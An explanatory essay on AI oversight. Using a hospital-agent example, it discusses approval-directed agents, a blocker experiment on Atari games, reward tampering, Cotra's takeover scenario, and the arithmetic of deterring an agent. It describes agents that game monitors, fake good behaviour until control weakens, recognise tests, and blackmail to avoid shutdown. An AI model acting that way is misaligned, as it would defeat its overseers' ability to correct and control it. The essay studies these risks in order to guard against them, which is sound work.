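# Can an AI agent still take a catastrophic action that its overseer would plainly refuse?

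## What are the agent, the overseer and the obviously harmful action?

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task by choosing one action after another and checking the result of each. Agents write software, read email and make bank transfers, and their use has grown fast. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites an estimate that annual spending on AI coding tools had reached about $34 billion by September 2026, up from $4.4 billion in 2025.

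Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, have worried for years that an agent could take a disastrous step that nobody can reverse. An old, commonsense reply is that somebody competent will be watching and a disastrous step will look disastrous, so the watcher will refuse it or will have trained the agent not to take it long before. Several terms in this reply need to be defined before anyone can test it.

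Suppose a regional hospital network has an AI agent manage its supplies and computer systems. The network has twelve hospitals, one central store of drugs and equipment, and one database of patient records. The agent orders stock, moves it between hospitals, installs software updates and maintains the shared reference tables, including the one staff use to look up drug doses.

### How an agent works

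Most current agents are built around a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. On its own, the model only produces text. Gunsilius and colleagues describe how it becomes an agent. The model writes the name and details of an action in a fixed format, for instance a request to read the stock level of an antibiotic. An ordinary program runs the action and adds the result to the text in front of the model, which then names its next action. This repeats until the task is done. Engineers call the available actions "tools" and the surrounding program the "harness". Gunsilius and colleagues quote a popular short definition that uses the first of these terms, saying that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

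Some tools gather information and others have side effects. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on enforcing rules for agents, gives reading an email as an example of gathering information and a bank transfer as an example of a side effect. When the hospital agent looks up a stock level, it changes nothing at the hospitals. Most of the danger comes from actions that do change something, such as placing an order, overwriting a table or deleting a file. The language model cannot make these changes alone. It can write a command to delete a file, but the file is not deleted until the harness runs the command, which the harness does only within the permissions that people have given it. A check can therefore be added after the model writes a command and before the harness runs it.

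The loop also separates an agent from older automation. A script that orders 500 boxes of gloves every Monday will keep ordering them after the warehouse floods. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, defines an agent, unlike a fixed script, as a system that revises what it does next based on the results of its actions.

A goal-directed agent is a system that chooses actions for the results it expects from them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a chess program, which is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. According to the same paper, a language model that has only learned to imitate human text is not goal-directed, but developers usually make it so afterwards by training it to follow instructions and rewarding answers that people rate highly.

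*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes to the cheese eight times in ten, the best-fitting model of a cheese-seeking mouse predicts its moves with an average log-probability of −0.50. A coin flip predicts them with −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores zero. Oddly, as the paper points out, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as far from chance.

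However, past behaviour does not settle the matter. In the essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah imagines two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly. One works out the best move from the rules, while the other looks it up in a giant table. Nobody watching them play ordinary games could tell them apart. But if the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the program that plans still plays perfectly, while the one with the table loses to almost anybody. In Shah's view, a system is goal-directed if its goal lets us predict what it will do in circumstances it has not met before. He admits that nobody has a sharp definition of what should count as a goal. Still, the example matters for oversight because an agent with a long record of good conduct in familiar situations could behave quite differently in a new one.

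### Where an overseer can step in

The overseer is the person, AI system or team that judges the agent's actions and can refuse, penalise or stop them. In the hospital network, this could be the chief pharmacist, the IT department, a second AI model that reads the agent's commands, or the company that built the agent. Shah, Irpan and colleagues set out Google DeepMind's plans in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They expect that people alone will not be able to supervise sufficiently powerful systems, and they want AI systems to do part of the overseeing.

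An overseer can score the agent's behaviour in training, accept or refuse an action before it runs, and monitor the agent while it works or afterwards.

During training the model attempts many tasks, and a person or a program scores each attempt with a number called a reward. As *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes, an update then makes the model favour responses with higher rewards. The update is θ ← θ + ηĝ, where θ is the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour; ĝ is an estimate of the direction in which to shift them to raise the average reward; and η sets the size of the step. Many such steps change the model's habits, which *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes more exactly as reshaping the probability distribution over its outputs. If attempts to overwrite patient files earn low rewards,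 the agent comes to make such attempts less often. Engineers hope that it will also make them less often in databases that its training never included.

A low reward makes an action less likely but doesn't rule it out. Reward also acts only on what the model has produced. An agent that never tried to delete a database in training has never been penalized for it, so any restraint it shows must carry over from other cases. A refusal doesn't teach the agent anything lasting by itself either. Gunsilius and colleagues explain that a model's parameters stay fixed while people use it, and that it remembers nothing from one session to the next unless the harness stores notes for it. If the pharmacist refuses an order, that order does not go out, but the agent's habits change only if its developers later use the refusal in training.

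Under prior approval, an action runs only after the overseer has accepted it. The harness holds the command back, shows it to the overseer and waits for a decision. The overseer can be an automated system. Shah and colleagues describe automatic "shields", which verify that an action is safe before it takes effect, and mention an AI system for cooling data centres that used one to stay within safe operating limits. They also suggest training agents to check with the user before any important and irreversible action. That is weaker because it depends on the agent to recognise that an action is important and to ask, whereas a check in the harness applies whether or not the agent asks.

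Approval takes time, so if the hospital agent takes several thousand actions a day, the network will probably require approval only for some of them, say deletions, large orders and changes to the dosing table. Somebody then has to list those actions in advance, and the agent can take any action not on the list without anyone deciding whether it should.

Monitoring covers those actions too. The harness can log every message, command and result, and an overseer can read the log as the agent works or at the end of the day. Shah and colleagues propose monitoring in layers, with an automatic monitor that is cheap to run reading everything and passing suspicious or unclear cases to a more capable and more expensive one. A monitor that follows the agent live can halt it mid-task, but somebody who reads the log the next morning can only repair the damage, where possible, and send the case back to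 the developers. Shah and colleagues treat monitoring and limits on the agent's access as a second line of defence, which should contain the harm even if training has failed to produce a well-behaved agent.

### Which actions are catastrophic, and to whom it shows

An action is catastrophic if its harm is both very large and impossible to undo. If the hospital agent orders ten times too many gloves, the action is not catastrophic, because the network can send them back or pay for them. A single patient's death from a wrong dose cannot be undone, but it is not large enough to count as catastrophic here. Hospitals already suffer errors on that scale, and they can investigate one and change their procedures before the next.

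Shah and colleagues use "severe harm" to mean an incident that significantly harms humanity, and they deliberately leave the exact threshold open. A self-driving car crash falls below it, since fatal crashes happen regularly anyway, and the permanent destruction of humanity lies above it. They argue that society should decide where the line falls between the two. A disaster in one region's hospitals would probably not qualify, but it has the same structure on a smaller scale, with many deaths and no way to take back the action that caused them. The most general case of something that cannot be undone is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, experts disagree about how likely this is.

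This definition does not depend on what the overseer thinks. An experiment with Atari video games instead counted an action as catastrophic whenever the overseer judged it so. Under that definition the overseer could never miss a catastrophe, which would settle the main question in advance. It is better to establish first what happens to the patients, and then ask who could have foreseen it.

Suppose the hospital agent issues a command to delete all patient records, including backups. Doctors in twelve hospitals would no longer know their patients' allergies, which medicines they take or who is halfway through chemotherapy. This is an obviously harmful action, meaning one that a competent overseer would refuse on seeing it plainly described. An overseer who read "delete every patient record in the network" would need no special training and hardly any time to refuse it.

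Suppose the agent edits the dosing table instead. It raises the recommended dose of one drug for newborns with weak kidneys, by an amount that looks like a routine revision. A hospital manager and most doctors would see one changed number among several thousand. A specialist in newborn medication would ask where the figure came from. Every hospital in the network uses the table, and patients may die before anyone connects the deaths. This is subtle harm, meaning harm that a competent overseer would not recognise from the action as it appears.

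With the reserves, the harm builds up over time. Suppose the network holds enough of its critical drugs to last 60 days without a delivery, and the agent cuts the reserve by two days' worth each week. Each weekly order looks sensible, because stock expires and storage costs money. After 25 weeks, the reserve would last only ten days. If an epidemic or a failed supplier then cuts off deliveries for a month, the hospitals run out. This is harm by sequence, in which steps that each look acceptable alone cause harm together. Expertise doesn't help here in the way it helps with the dosing table. Even an excellent pharmacist could study the order for week 14 and find nothing wrong, because that order does little damage by itself. To see the harm, she would need the figures for the whole half-year and a reason to look at them.

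The agent need not intend the harm. It might delete the records because it has mistaken them for duplicates, or run down the reserves because somebody told it to cut costs. Shah and colleagues distinguish mistakes, where the AI system does not know its action will cause harm, from misalignment, where it knowingly causes harm that its developers did not want. An overseer who refuses the deletion prevents it in either case.

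Even the deletion is not always obvious. That depends on the overseer's expertise, how the action is presented and how much time the overseer has. A database engineer will understand more from a line of code than a manager will. The same deletion could appear as a plain sentence, as a command in a programming language, or as item 212 in a list of routine maintenance. An engineer who would catch the command in half a minute may miss it in two seconds. The definition of an obviously harmful action assumes a competent overseer with a plain description and enough time to read it. Researchers can measure whether real overseers have these advantages.

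Even when an action is presented clearly, the overseer may not know enough to judge it. Shah and colleagues give the example of a person judging a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. The person can see the move and may know the game well, but still cannot tell whether the move is good. Similarly, if an agent understood pharmacology far better than the hospital's own specialists, they could not tell whether its dosing table was good unless they had what researchers call informed oversight, in which the overseer knows everything relevant that the agent knows about its action.

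There are therefore two questions. First, could an agent like this one delete all the patient records even though a competent overseer scores its behaviour in training, can refuse its actions before they run and monitors its work? Second, are the altered dosing table and the shrinking reserves entirely outside the scope of the commonsense reply, because the overseer sees no single action she would think of refusing, even though she would never accept the outcome?

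## Why would an overseer's refusal prevent a catastrophe?

A competent overseer would refuse to let the agent delete every patient record. Whether that prevents the deletion depends on how the refusal affects the agent's choice of action. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed one answer in *Approval directed agents* (2014). In his example, a person called Hugh oversees an AI system called Arthur. Before each action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each option if he considered it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating.

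### Choosing by the overseer's rating

As a formula, the rule for this approval-directed agent is

a* = argmaxₐ E[R(a)]

Here a is a possible action and R(a) is the rating between 0 and 1 that Hugh would give it after a few hours' thought. Arthur cannot be certain of the rating, so it uses the expected value E, an average of the ratings Hugh might give, weighted by their probability. The operator argmax picks the action for which this average is highest. A goal-directed agent follows a different rule:

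a* = argmaxₐ Σₒ P(o | a) · U(o)

The rule multiplies the probability P(o | a) of each outcome o that might follow from an action a by U(o), the outcome's value for the agent's goal, and adds up the results. Hugh's opinion is not part of this calculation.

Suppose the hospital network's servers are nearly full and the agent has the job of freeing space. It compares three actions (the figures are invented):

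| Action | Space freed | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|
| Delete every patient record, including backups | 400 terabytes | 0.01 |
| Move scans older than ten years to a cheaper archive | 120 terabytes | 0.82 |
| Ask the IT department to buy more disks | none | 0.60 |

Arthur is 99% sure that Hugh would rate the deletion 0, and leaves a 1% chance that it has misread Hugh and he would rate it 1. It gives archiving the scans an 80% chance of a 0.9 and a 20% chance of a 0.5, since radiologists might need the old scans often. The approval-directed agent therefore archives the scans, while a goal-directed agent whose only goal is free space deletes the records.

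The designers of the goal-directed agent could add protecting the patient records to its goal, but then they would also have to think of the payroll, the dosing table and everything else it might delete. Hugh doesn't have to foresee any of this, because even in a situation that nobody expected, an approval-directed agent does what its overseer would most approve of.

Arthur predicts how Hugh would rate each action instead of asking him, so one person can oversee many agents, and the imagined Hugh can take hours over a decision that Arthur makes in a second. This also means that only Arthur's prediction of a refusal stops it from carrying out the deletion. If it wrongly predicts approval, Hugh gets no chance to refuse. Christiano suggests that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him even if it already knows what he wants. Arthur will then also ask when it wrongly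 believes that it knows. Another of his essays, *In defense of maximization*, describes an overseer who reviews a small fraction of actions before they run, while the agent chooses every action as if it might be reviewed.

Christiano claims that Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh. An excellent action that Hugh would not appreciate gets a low rating, and Arthur passes over an action if it cannot tell that Hugh would like it. This makes Arthur less capable. In chess, for example, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. That loss seems acceptable for preventing catastrophes, since the hospitals lose little if their agent passes up a brilliant plan that the chief pharmacist can't follow.

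The rule still picks the highest-rated option even if Hugh would dislike all of them, so the list should always include something harmless. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives the agent a cautious default, which may be to do nothing. Any other action loses points according to how far several overseers' evaluations of it differ from their evaluations of the default.

Christiano also thought that the design "fails gracefully". Suppose Hugh is apathetic and rates proposals at a glance. Arthur then does careless work, because that is enough to get a good rating, but it does not start working against him. People would soon notice, unless Hugh had approved of actions that hid the problem. In Christiano's view, a goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong goal is more dangerous because it has a reason to hide the mistake from anyone who might correct it. And if Arthur is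 cleverer than Hugh expected, some of its cleverness goes unused, which people can fix by trial and error. However, trial and error works only if the errors are survivable. If Hugh rates at a glance, he could approve the altered dosing table as easily as a careless stock order, and patients could die even though Arthur meant no harm.

The scale of the ratings matters too, especially when a disaster is unlikely. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing if Arthur drives across, and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives a 1 to whichever action is actually best and a 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Hugh can prevent this by penalising a collapse far more than a needless detour. If he gives a collapse 0, a safe crossing 1 and the detour 0.995, the detour has a higher expected rating than driving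 across, 0.995 compared with 0.99. He can also reserve high ratings for crossings Arthur knows to be safe. The hospital agent would face the same choice with a software update that had a 1% chance of wiping the records.

### AI systems that help to judge

In 2014 Christiano could only sketch how to build such an agent. In December 2022, while at the Alignment Research Center, he described a more practical training procedure in a written debate with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture.

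In this version, a planning AI makes many decisions. Its developers pick some at random and evaluate them with the help of supervisor AIs, which can point out consequences that a person would miss. If the evaluations are good enough, any action that the planner knows people would dislike on reflection will predictably earn a low reward. Better actions then earn higher rewards, so training favours a planner that tries to take good actions.

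The claim covers only what the planner knows. If the planner has mistaken the patient records for duplicates, it does not know that anyone would object to deleting them, so the supervisors have to find the error themselves.

Alfour doubted that the supervisors would keep up with the planner. He imagined supervisors who can judge plans for one day ahead, and a planner that learns to avoid bad one-day plans. The planner then becomes able to plan years ahead and recommends a harmful long plan, which the supervisors approve. Christiano asked how the planner had gained this ability, and why the supervisors had not gained it in the same way. In his scheme, the planner and the supervisor are two parts of one model and see the same data. Developers train one part to make good plans and the other to answer questions about them accurately.

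This is a good reply to a story in which only the planner improves, but the supervisor may still not use everything the planner has learned. Christiano said that his own research concerned this gap, where the planner implicitly understands a consequence of its plan but the supervisor doesn't use that understanding. He named two main ways the procedure could fail. The evaluations might not be good enough, or training might produce a model that earns high rewards only to serve its own aims, which it then pursues in situations unlike its training.

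### What the argument assumes

Christiano's two designs and prior approval all rely on premises from the same short list.

1. The overseer sees the action. A description of it reaches the overseer, and the description is accurate enough to judge by.
2. The overseer recognises the harm. For weak systems a person may be enough, but the essay *Learning with catastrophes* recommends a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the agent and has informed oversight.
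3. The overseer judges in time, before the action runs or at least before its harm is beyond repair.
4. The refusal binds. Once the overseer has said no, the action does not happen, and the agent does not bring about the same result in some other way. The harness can enforce this for the commands that pass through it. Developers also try to train agents to respect it. Anthropic, for example, begins the list of aims in its 2026 constitution for its Claude models with not undermining appropriate human oversight.
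5. Where refusal works only through training, the agent carries the lesson over to situations that its training did not include.

If every action needs prior approval, premises 1 to 4 are enough to show that the overseer's refusal would prevent a catastrophe, even if the agent is reckless. If the developers rely on training alone, the conclusion depends on premise 5 and on the quality of the judgments people made during training.

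The argument also depends on all of its premises holding at once. Suppose each of the first four holds for 99% of dangerous actions, and that they fail independently. All four then hold for about 96% of dangerous actions, so about one in 25 is not reliably stopped.

### An early experiment with video games

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested how well a person could block catastrophes while an agent was still learning. Their agents learned three Atari games by trial and error, with no prior knowledge of what was dangerous. Nothing in an Atari game is truly catastrophic, so the researchers chose one outcome in each game to treat as a catastrophe that the agent must never cause. In Pong, a table-tennis game, it was moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was shooting the agent's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it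 was losing a life on the first level.

For about four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the researcher blocked the move, substituted a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. The team then trained a neural network, the "Blocker", to imitate these decisions. They set it to block whenever its prediction was uncertain, since a needless block does far less harm than a missed catastrophe. The Blocker took over for another 12 to 24 hours with the game at full speed.

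Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. When the person and then the Blocker oversaw the agents, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by agents it had not been trained on, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, deaths fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, but did not stop entirely.

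Saunders and colleagues also tested replacing blocking with penalties. After an initial period in which a person blocked the agent's catastrophic moves, the agent could make them but lost a large number of points each time. In Pong and Road Runner the penalty exceeded anything it could gain by playing, yet in all three games it still caused catastrophes at a low rate. In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting. An agent that had mastered the game rarely reached the forbidden zone, and as it continued to learn, its probability of making a catastrophic move varied between one in a billion and three in ten. It had to enter the zone again to relearn how bad that was, whereas a Blocker that keeps watching does not depend on the agent's memory.

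The experiment's conditions favoured the overseer. The researchers chose only catastrophes that a player can avert at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the game. The game also ran slowly, which gave the overseer time, and a move the overseer blocked could not happen. The experiment therefore shows that refusal can work when premises 1 to 4 hold, which its design almost guaranteed.

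Saunders and colleagues did not expect the method to scale, because of the human labour it required. They estimated the time a person must spend watching as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time needed to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations the person must watch for each catastrophe. In Pong, a judgment took 0.8 seconds, the Blocker needed 120 examples, and one came up in every 166 observations, which gives a little over four hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. If it had been that careful from the start, the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of watching around the clock. For Montezuma's Revenge, a harder game in which the agent can fall off ledges in many different rooms, the researchers put the figure at a year or more.

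So a careful agent takes more of a person's time to oversee in this way, because nearly all the moves the person watches are harmless. The figures do not transfer directly to current agents. The Blocker had to learn what a catastrophe looks like from pixels, whereas a language model has been trained on text about hospitals and databases and can recognise a command to delete patient records without 120 examples. But a person watching for rare disasters still has to watch the harmless actions in between.

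### Searching for high ratings

The first version of the Blocker for Road Runner worked well until the agent had played about 16 million frames. Deaths then rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Dying at the right moment let the agent repeat the first level, where it could score more points than on the second, and it had found a way to die that the Blocker did not recognise. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels among the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. The agent had learned to get past the Blocker without intending to fool anyone, because it tried many moves and training reinforced whatever scored well, including moves the Blocker had wrongly allowed.

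Christiano's *In defense of maximization* considers the same danger for approval-directed agents. People want actions with good consequences, and a rating is only a proxy for how good the consequences are. The two usually agree, but they are most likely to differ at the extreme, where the highest-rated action may be one the overseer has misunderstood.

The danger grows with the number of actions the agent compares, even if the chief pharmacist's competence stays the same. Suppose one candidate in 100,000 is a harmful action that the pharmacist would mistakenly rate at 1.0, while the best honest candidate gets 0.9. An agent that compares three candidates will almost never find one of these harmful actions, but an agent that compares a million will find about ten and, following its rule, take one of them.

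Training can also be a form of search. If developers have rewarded an agent over many rounds for whatever people rated highly, its proposals reflect a long search even if it offers only two or three. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports on language models trained to win over simulated audiences in tasks such as selling products. In one case, a model that gained 5.93 points with the simulated audience gained 6.2% with real people. The paper warns that a model that adopts a strategy merely because it raises approval is not being guided by truthfulness or safety.

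Christiano's first reply is that Hugh rates single actions. An agent that searches over long sequences of actions might find one that gradually persuades the overseer to accept something harmful. An agent that searches over single actions can only find ones that the overseer misjudges, which is a smaller problem. (*MONA* (2025) describes a training method that also combines approval with short-sighted optimisation.) The size of this smaller problem depends on what counts as an action. There is far more room for a mistake if one action can be three paragraphs of English or a long program than if the agent can only choose among four buttons.

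Christiano's other main reply is that the overseer should be smarter than whatever generates the proposals. AI systems as capable as the agent can look for misunderstandings and raise the strongest objections, or two agents can argue for rival proposals while the overseer moderates. Slightly weaker systems can check the rating process beforehand. He thinks these measures are plausibly sufficient, though he would feel more comfortable with an agent that did not apply its ingenuity to exploiting its users at all. In the example of the million candidates, better overseers would make mistaken ratings rarer, but those ratings would have to become rarer as fast as the search grew.

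An agent might also raise its ratings by interfering with how people record them. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) shows why it helps to judge an action before it runs. If the rating comes afterwards, an ordinary agent learns to maximise δ(a) + c(a), where δ(a) is the overseer's true approval of action a and c(a) is any change the action makes to the recorded rating. If a person rates a written proposal first, the action cannot affect that rating, so c(a) drops out.

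A person cannot practically approve every step of training, so Uesato and colleagues have the agent draw two actions independently. The agent carries out one and learns only from the rating of the other, so tampering by the first has no systematic effect on which actions the agent learns to prefer. In a simulated three-dimensional world, ordinary agents tampered with their feedback, while agents trained this way did not and still did their tasks well. The proof assumes that tampering shifts all ratings in a given situation by the same amount. It also assumes that the overseer's approval is accurate to begin with, so the method does not help when the overseer misjudges an action.

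The AI safety researcher Abram Demski makes a related point in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018). An agent that seeks high future ratings has a reason to manipulate the people who will give them. Steven Byrnes takes up this analysis in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). IDA refers to the training methods Christiano hoped would produce approval-directed agents. Byrnes doubts that those methods would work well, but he thinks the basic idea may be sound. A plan to brainwash the overseer gets a low rating if today's overseer judges it, because today's overseer has not been brainwashed. Byrnes compares this to a man who is proud of his honesty and would not trick a friend he admires into thinking him honest, because he can imagine how appalled the friend would be by the plan.

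Byrnes considers two difficulties that Demski raised unresolved. First, a capable agent might evaluate billions or trillions of plans, too many for any person to rate, so a learned model would have to rate them in the overseer's place, and its ratings might differ from the overseer's. That model would have to be very poor to misjudge a plan to delete all patient records. Second, the overseer may not know enough to rate a plan at all, and even a model that imitated the overseer perfectly would not fix this.

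## Does an agent penalised for harmful actions stop taking them?

Suppose the hospital agent's developers build a practice copy of the network's computer systems. They give the agent thousands of maintenance tasks there and penalise it every time it deletes patient records, until it stops trying. A policy is the rule, written down or not, that determines what the agent does in each situation, and two policies could produce this behaviour. One is never to delete patient records, and the other is to delete them whenever that helps with the task and no penalty would follow.

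In the practice copy a penalty always follows, so the agent leaves the records alone and earns the same rewards under either policy. A training update depends only on the agent's actions and rewards, so the rewards cannot favour one policy over the other. Which policy the agent ends up with must depend on something else, such as which is easier for the neural network to learn.

That tie assumes the graders never make mistakes. Suppose the agent has 1,000 chances to delete records, the graders would miss 50 of the deletions, and each missed deletion earns 10 points because the task gets done faster. An agent that can tell which 50 they are, and deletes records only then, earns 500 points more than one that never deletes anything, so training now favours it. This requires predicting the graders' mistakes, which a weak system cannot do reliably.

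### Christiano's fork

Christiano described the same two possibilities in his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023). He starts with outcome-based training, which rewards an agent for measured results regardless of how it achieved them. He expects developers to rely on it more as AI systems move into work that people understand poorly, because people can often judge a result even when they can't judge the decisions behind it.

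An agent can also earn a high reward by making the result look better than it is. Christiano describes a spectrum of ways to do this, from mild to extreme. The agent might flatter the person who rates it, or hide its errors. At the extreme, AI systems together take control away from people so that nobody can go back and correct the ratings.

In one of Christiano's examples, a system ruins a server and a person gives it a low reward. Gradient descent, which trains a model by repeatedly making small adjustments to its parameters, might then produce a system that stops doing such things, or one that makes sure nobody ever gives it the low reward. Both avoid the penalty, and Christiano said it was "very unclear which one gradient descent gets you to". He put the chance of outcomes like the second in the tens of percent, but did not call them very likely.

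An audience member asked how much of the problem would remain if the system treated each reward as evidence of what people want, rather than as the goal itself. Such an agent would conclude from the penalties that people value their patient records, and would not delete them even when nobody was looking. Christiano replied that this depends on what the system initially assumes and how it interprets the evidence. With the wrong assumptions, an agent could take the same penalties as evidence that people object only to deletions they find out about.

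### Good behaviour until control weakens

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra examines where the worse branch could lead. Her first simplifying assumption is that AI companies race to train the most powerful models they can, without pausing before those models could defeat humanity. The second is that training on human feedback across many different tasks, if scaled up far enough, produces models that can advance science and technology on their own. The third is that the companies work hard to make everyday behaviour safe but take only basic and obvious precautions against a takeover. If all three hold, Cotra thinks an AI takeover is more likely than not. She adopts the first and third to find out what would happen if nobody did more, and does not claim that they are true.

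In Cotra's story, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex. Alex comes to understand that it is a model and learns how Magma trains it and how the people who rate it think. Those people make systematic mistakes, so deceiving them sometimes earns more reward than honesty. As long as they control the rewards, Alex does best by always appearing safe and manipulating them only now and then. Cotra calls this "playing the training game".

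Magma then puts many copies of Alex to work on research. People still reward Alex when things seem to be going well, but they understand less and less of what it does. Eventually Alex can get more reward by seizing control of it than by pleasing the people who give it. Cotra argues that Alex would gain from seizing control even if it wanted something other than reward, because control would give it the freedom and resources to pursue that. If people stop an early attempt, Magma's obvious response is to penalise Alex heavily. Cotra expects that to make Alex more patient and its behaviour harder for researchers to understand.

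Cotra accepts that ordinary training would deal with ordinary accidents. One of her examples is a model that erratically deletes an entire codebase, which a company has to fix before it can sell the model. On her account, Alex might look after the hospital's patient records faultlessly for years, but that would be little evidence of how it would behave once people could no longer penalise it.

Cotra expects the worse outcome because human graders make mistakes that a model can exploit, so her argument weakens as grading improves. Her scenario also has a sharp break between the laboratory and the outside world. She thinks it more likely that developers will keep training their models on the job for years, though she believes the argument still broadly applies. If people lost control gradually, they would at least have more chances to notice that an agent behaves worse where they check less.

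### The arithmetic of deterrence

If an agent does follow the second policy, its overseers can try to deter it. Suppose a harmful action gains the agent 10 if it goes unpunished and costs it 100 if it is punished, while doing nothing is worth 0. If p is the chance of punishment, the agent acts when

(1 − p) × 10 − p × 100 > 0

which simplifies to p < 10/110, or 1 in 11. For a gain G and a penalty L, the threshold is G/(G + L).

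| Gain if unpunished | Loss if punished | The agent acts if the chance of punishment is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1 in 11 (9.1%) |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 in 101 (1.0%) |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,001 (0.1%) |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 in 101 (99%) |

Making the penalty ten times larger cuts the threshold to about a tenth, but no penalty cuts it to zero. A larger penalty may be enough to deter everyday misconduct. If the hospital network checks a random 5% of the agent's actions, a penalty of 1,000 deters the agent but a penalty of 100 doesn't. A large gain raises the threshold, so in the last row the agent acts even if it is almost certain to be caught.

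A penalty can't deter an action that leaves nobody able to impose it. The chance of punishment is then zero, so L drops out of the calculation and any gain makes the action worthwhile for the agent. The commonsense reply is supposed to cover this kind of action.

The agent can act only on its own estimate of p, which may fall as the agent becomes more capable. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card (published safety assessment) for Anthropic's newest models, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 showed stronger covert capabilities than its predecessors. Anthropic did not think these capabilities were strong enough to overturn its case that the risk from misalignment is low, and Mowshowitz tentatively agrees.

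A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so no reward or penalty affects it at the moment it acts. The calculation of gains and penalties therefore applies only if training has left the model with something to protect. This might be its future rewards or, in the other kind of failure that Christiano describes, an arbitrary goal that it expects retraining to change.

An agent that has adopted the overseer's refusal as its own does not make the calculation. When asked to free space on the servers, it leaves the patient records alone whether or not anyone will check. Christiano's approval-directed agent would also do this if it correctly predicted its overseer's opinion. It would predict how the overseer would rate deleting the records unnoticed, and the overseer would rate that at least as badly as deleting them openly.

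### Would a bad agent give itself away?

An agent that avoids harm only when it expects a penalty will sometimes misjudge its chances. Suppose a harmful action would gain it 10, the penalty is 100, and it puts the chance of punishment at 5% when it is really 50%. It acts because it expects to lose only 5 on average, and its overseers catch it half the time. They could then study a failed attempt well before any agent was good enough to succeed. Christiano finds this plausible, and said that if the problem is real, researchers will probably get clear experimental evidence of it in advance. He thought it very likely that AI systems would do something crazy on a smaller scale, such as ruining a server, but a failure as extreme as AI systems taking over a country would surprise him.

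Christiano also warned against expecting a steady progression from small offences to large ones. An agent that understands how people respond might stop making small attempts quite early, because people will notice and penalise them. Developers can make this worse by adding each failure they catch to the training data as something to avoid. They then risk what he calls overfitting to the problems they are able to correct, and the agent might learn that bad behaviour has to be big enough to work. A small offence is therefore much more useful as evidence if developers use it to find out what went wrong than if they simply train it away.

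A more hopeful reply is that good behaviour may generalise broadly. An agent's skills carry over from training to the different tasks it meets in use, and its restraint might too. A live hospital database differs from the practice copy in many ways, but almost none of them affect whether someone should delete the patients' records. On this view, a change of setting matters only if the agent's restraint depended on something that changed.

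Developers cannot rehearse a real loss of control, because after any exercise they run, they are still in control and can retrain the agent. An agent that behaves well only while developers have that control will behave well in every exercise, provided that it recognises it as an exercise. Christiano adds that a single system may have no chance of success while all the others would stop it, so it could behave well until many systems turned against their overseers at once.

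Developers can test an agent by staging a fake opportunity to do harm. According to the last row of the table, an agent that saw a possible gain of 10,000 would act unless it was at least 99% sure that it would be punished, so a convincing enough fake would expose it. However, a chance to escape all human control permanently is also the hardest opportunity to fake convincingly.

### What training carried over

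*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how far such lessons generalise. In 2025 Anthropic had reported that models from several companies, including its own, sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In the best known of these, a model reading a company's email finds messages showing that a man called Kyle is about to shut the model down and is having an affair. Some models tried to blackmail him. Researchers use the term "honeypot" for scenarios like this, which offer a tempting chance to do wrong.

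Kutasov and colleagues mostly blame a gap in the training. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all the safety training consisted of conversations in which the model used no tools. That had been enough for models that people mainly chatted with, but the lessons did not carry over to agents. Details that have no bearing on whether an action is wrong can also affect behaviour. In a variant where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

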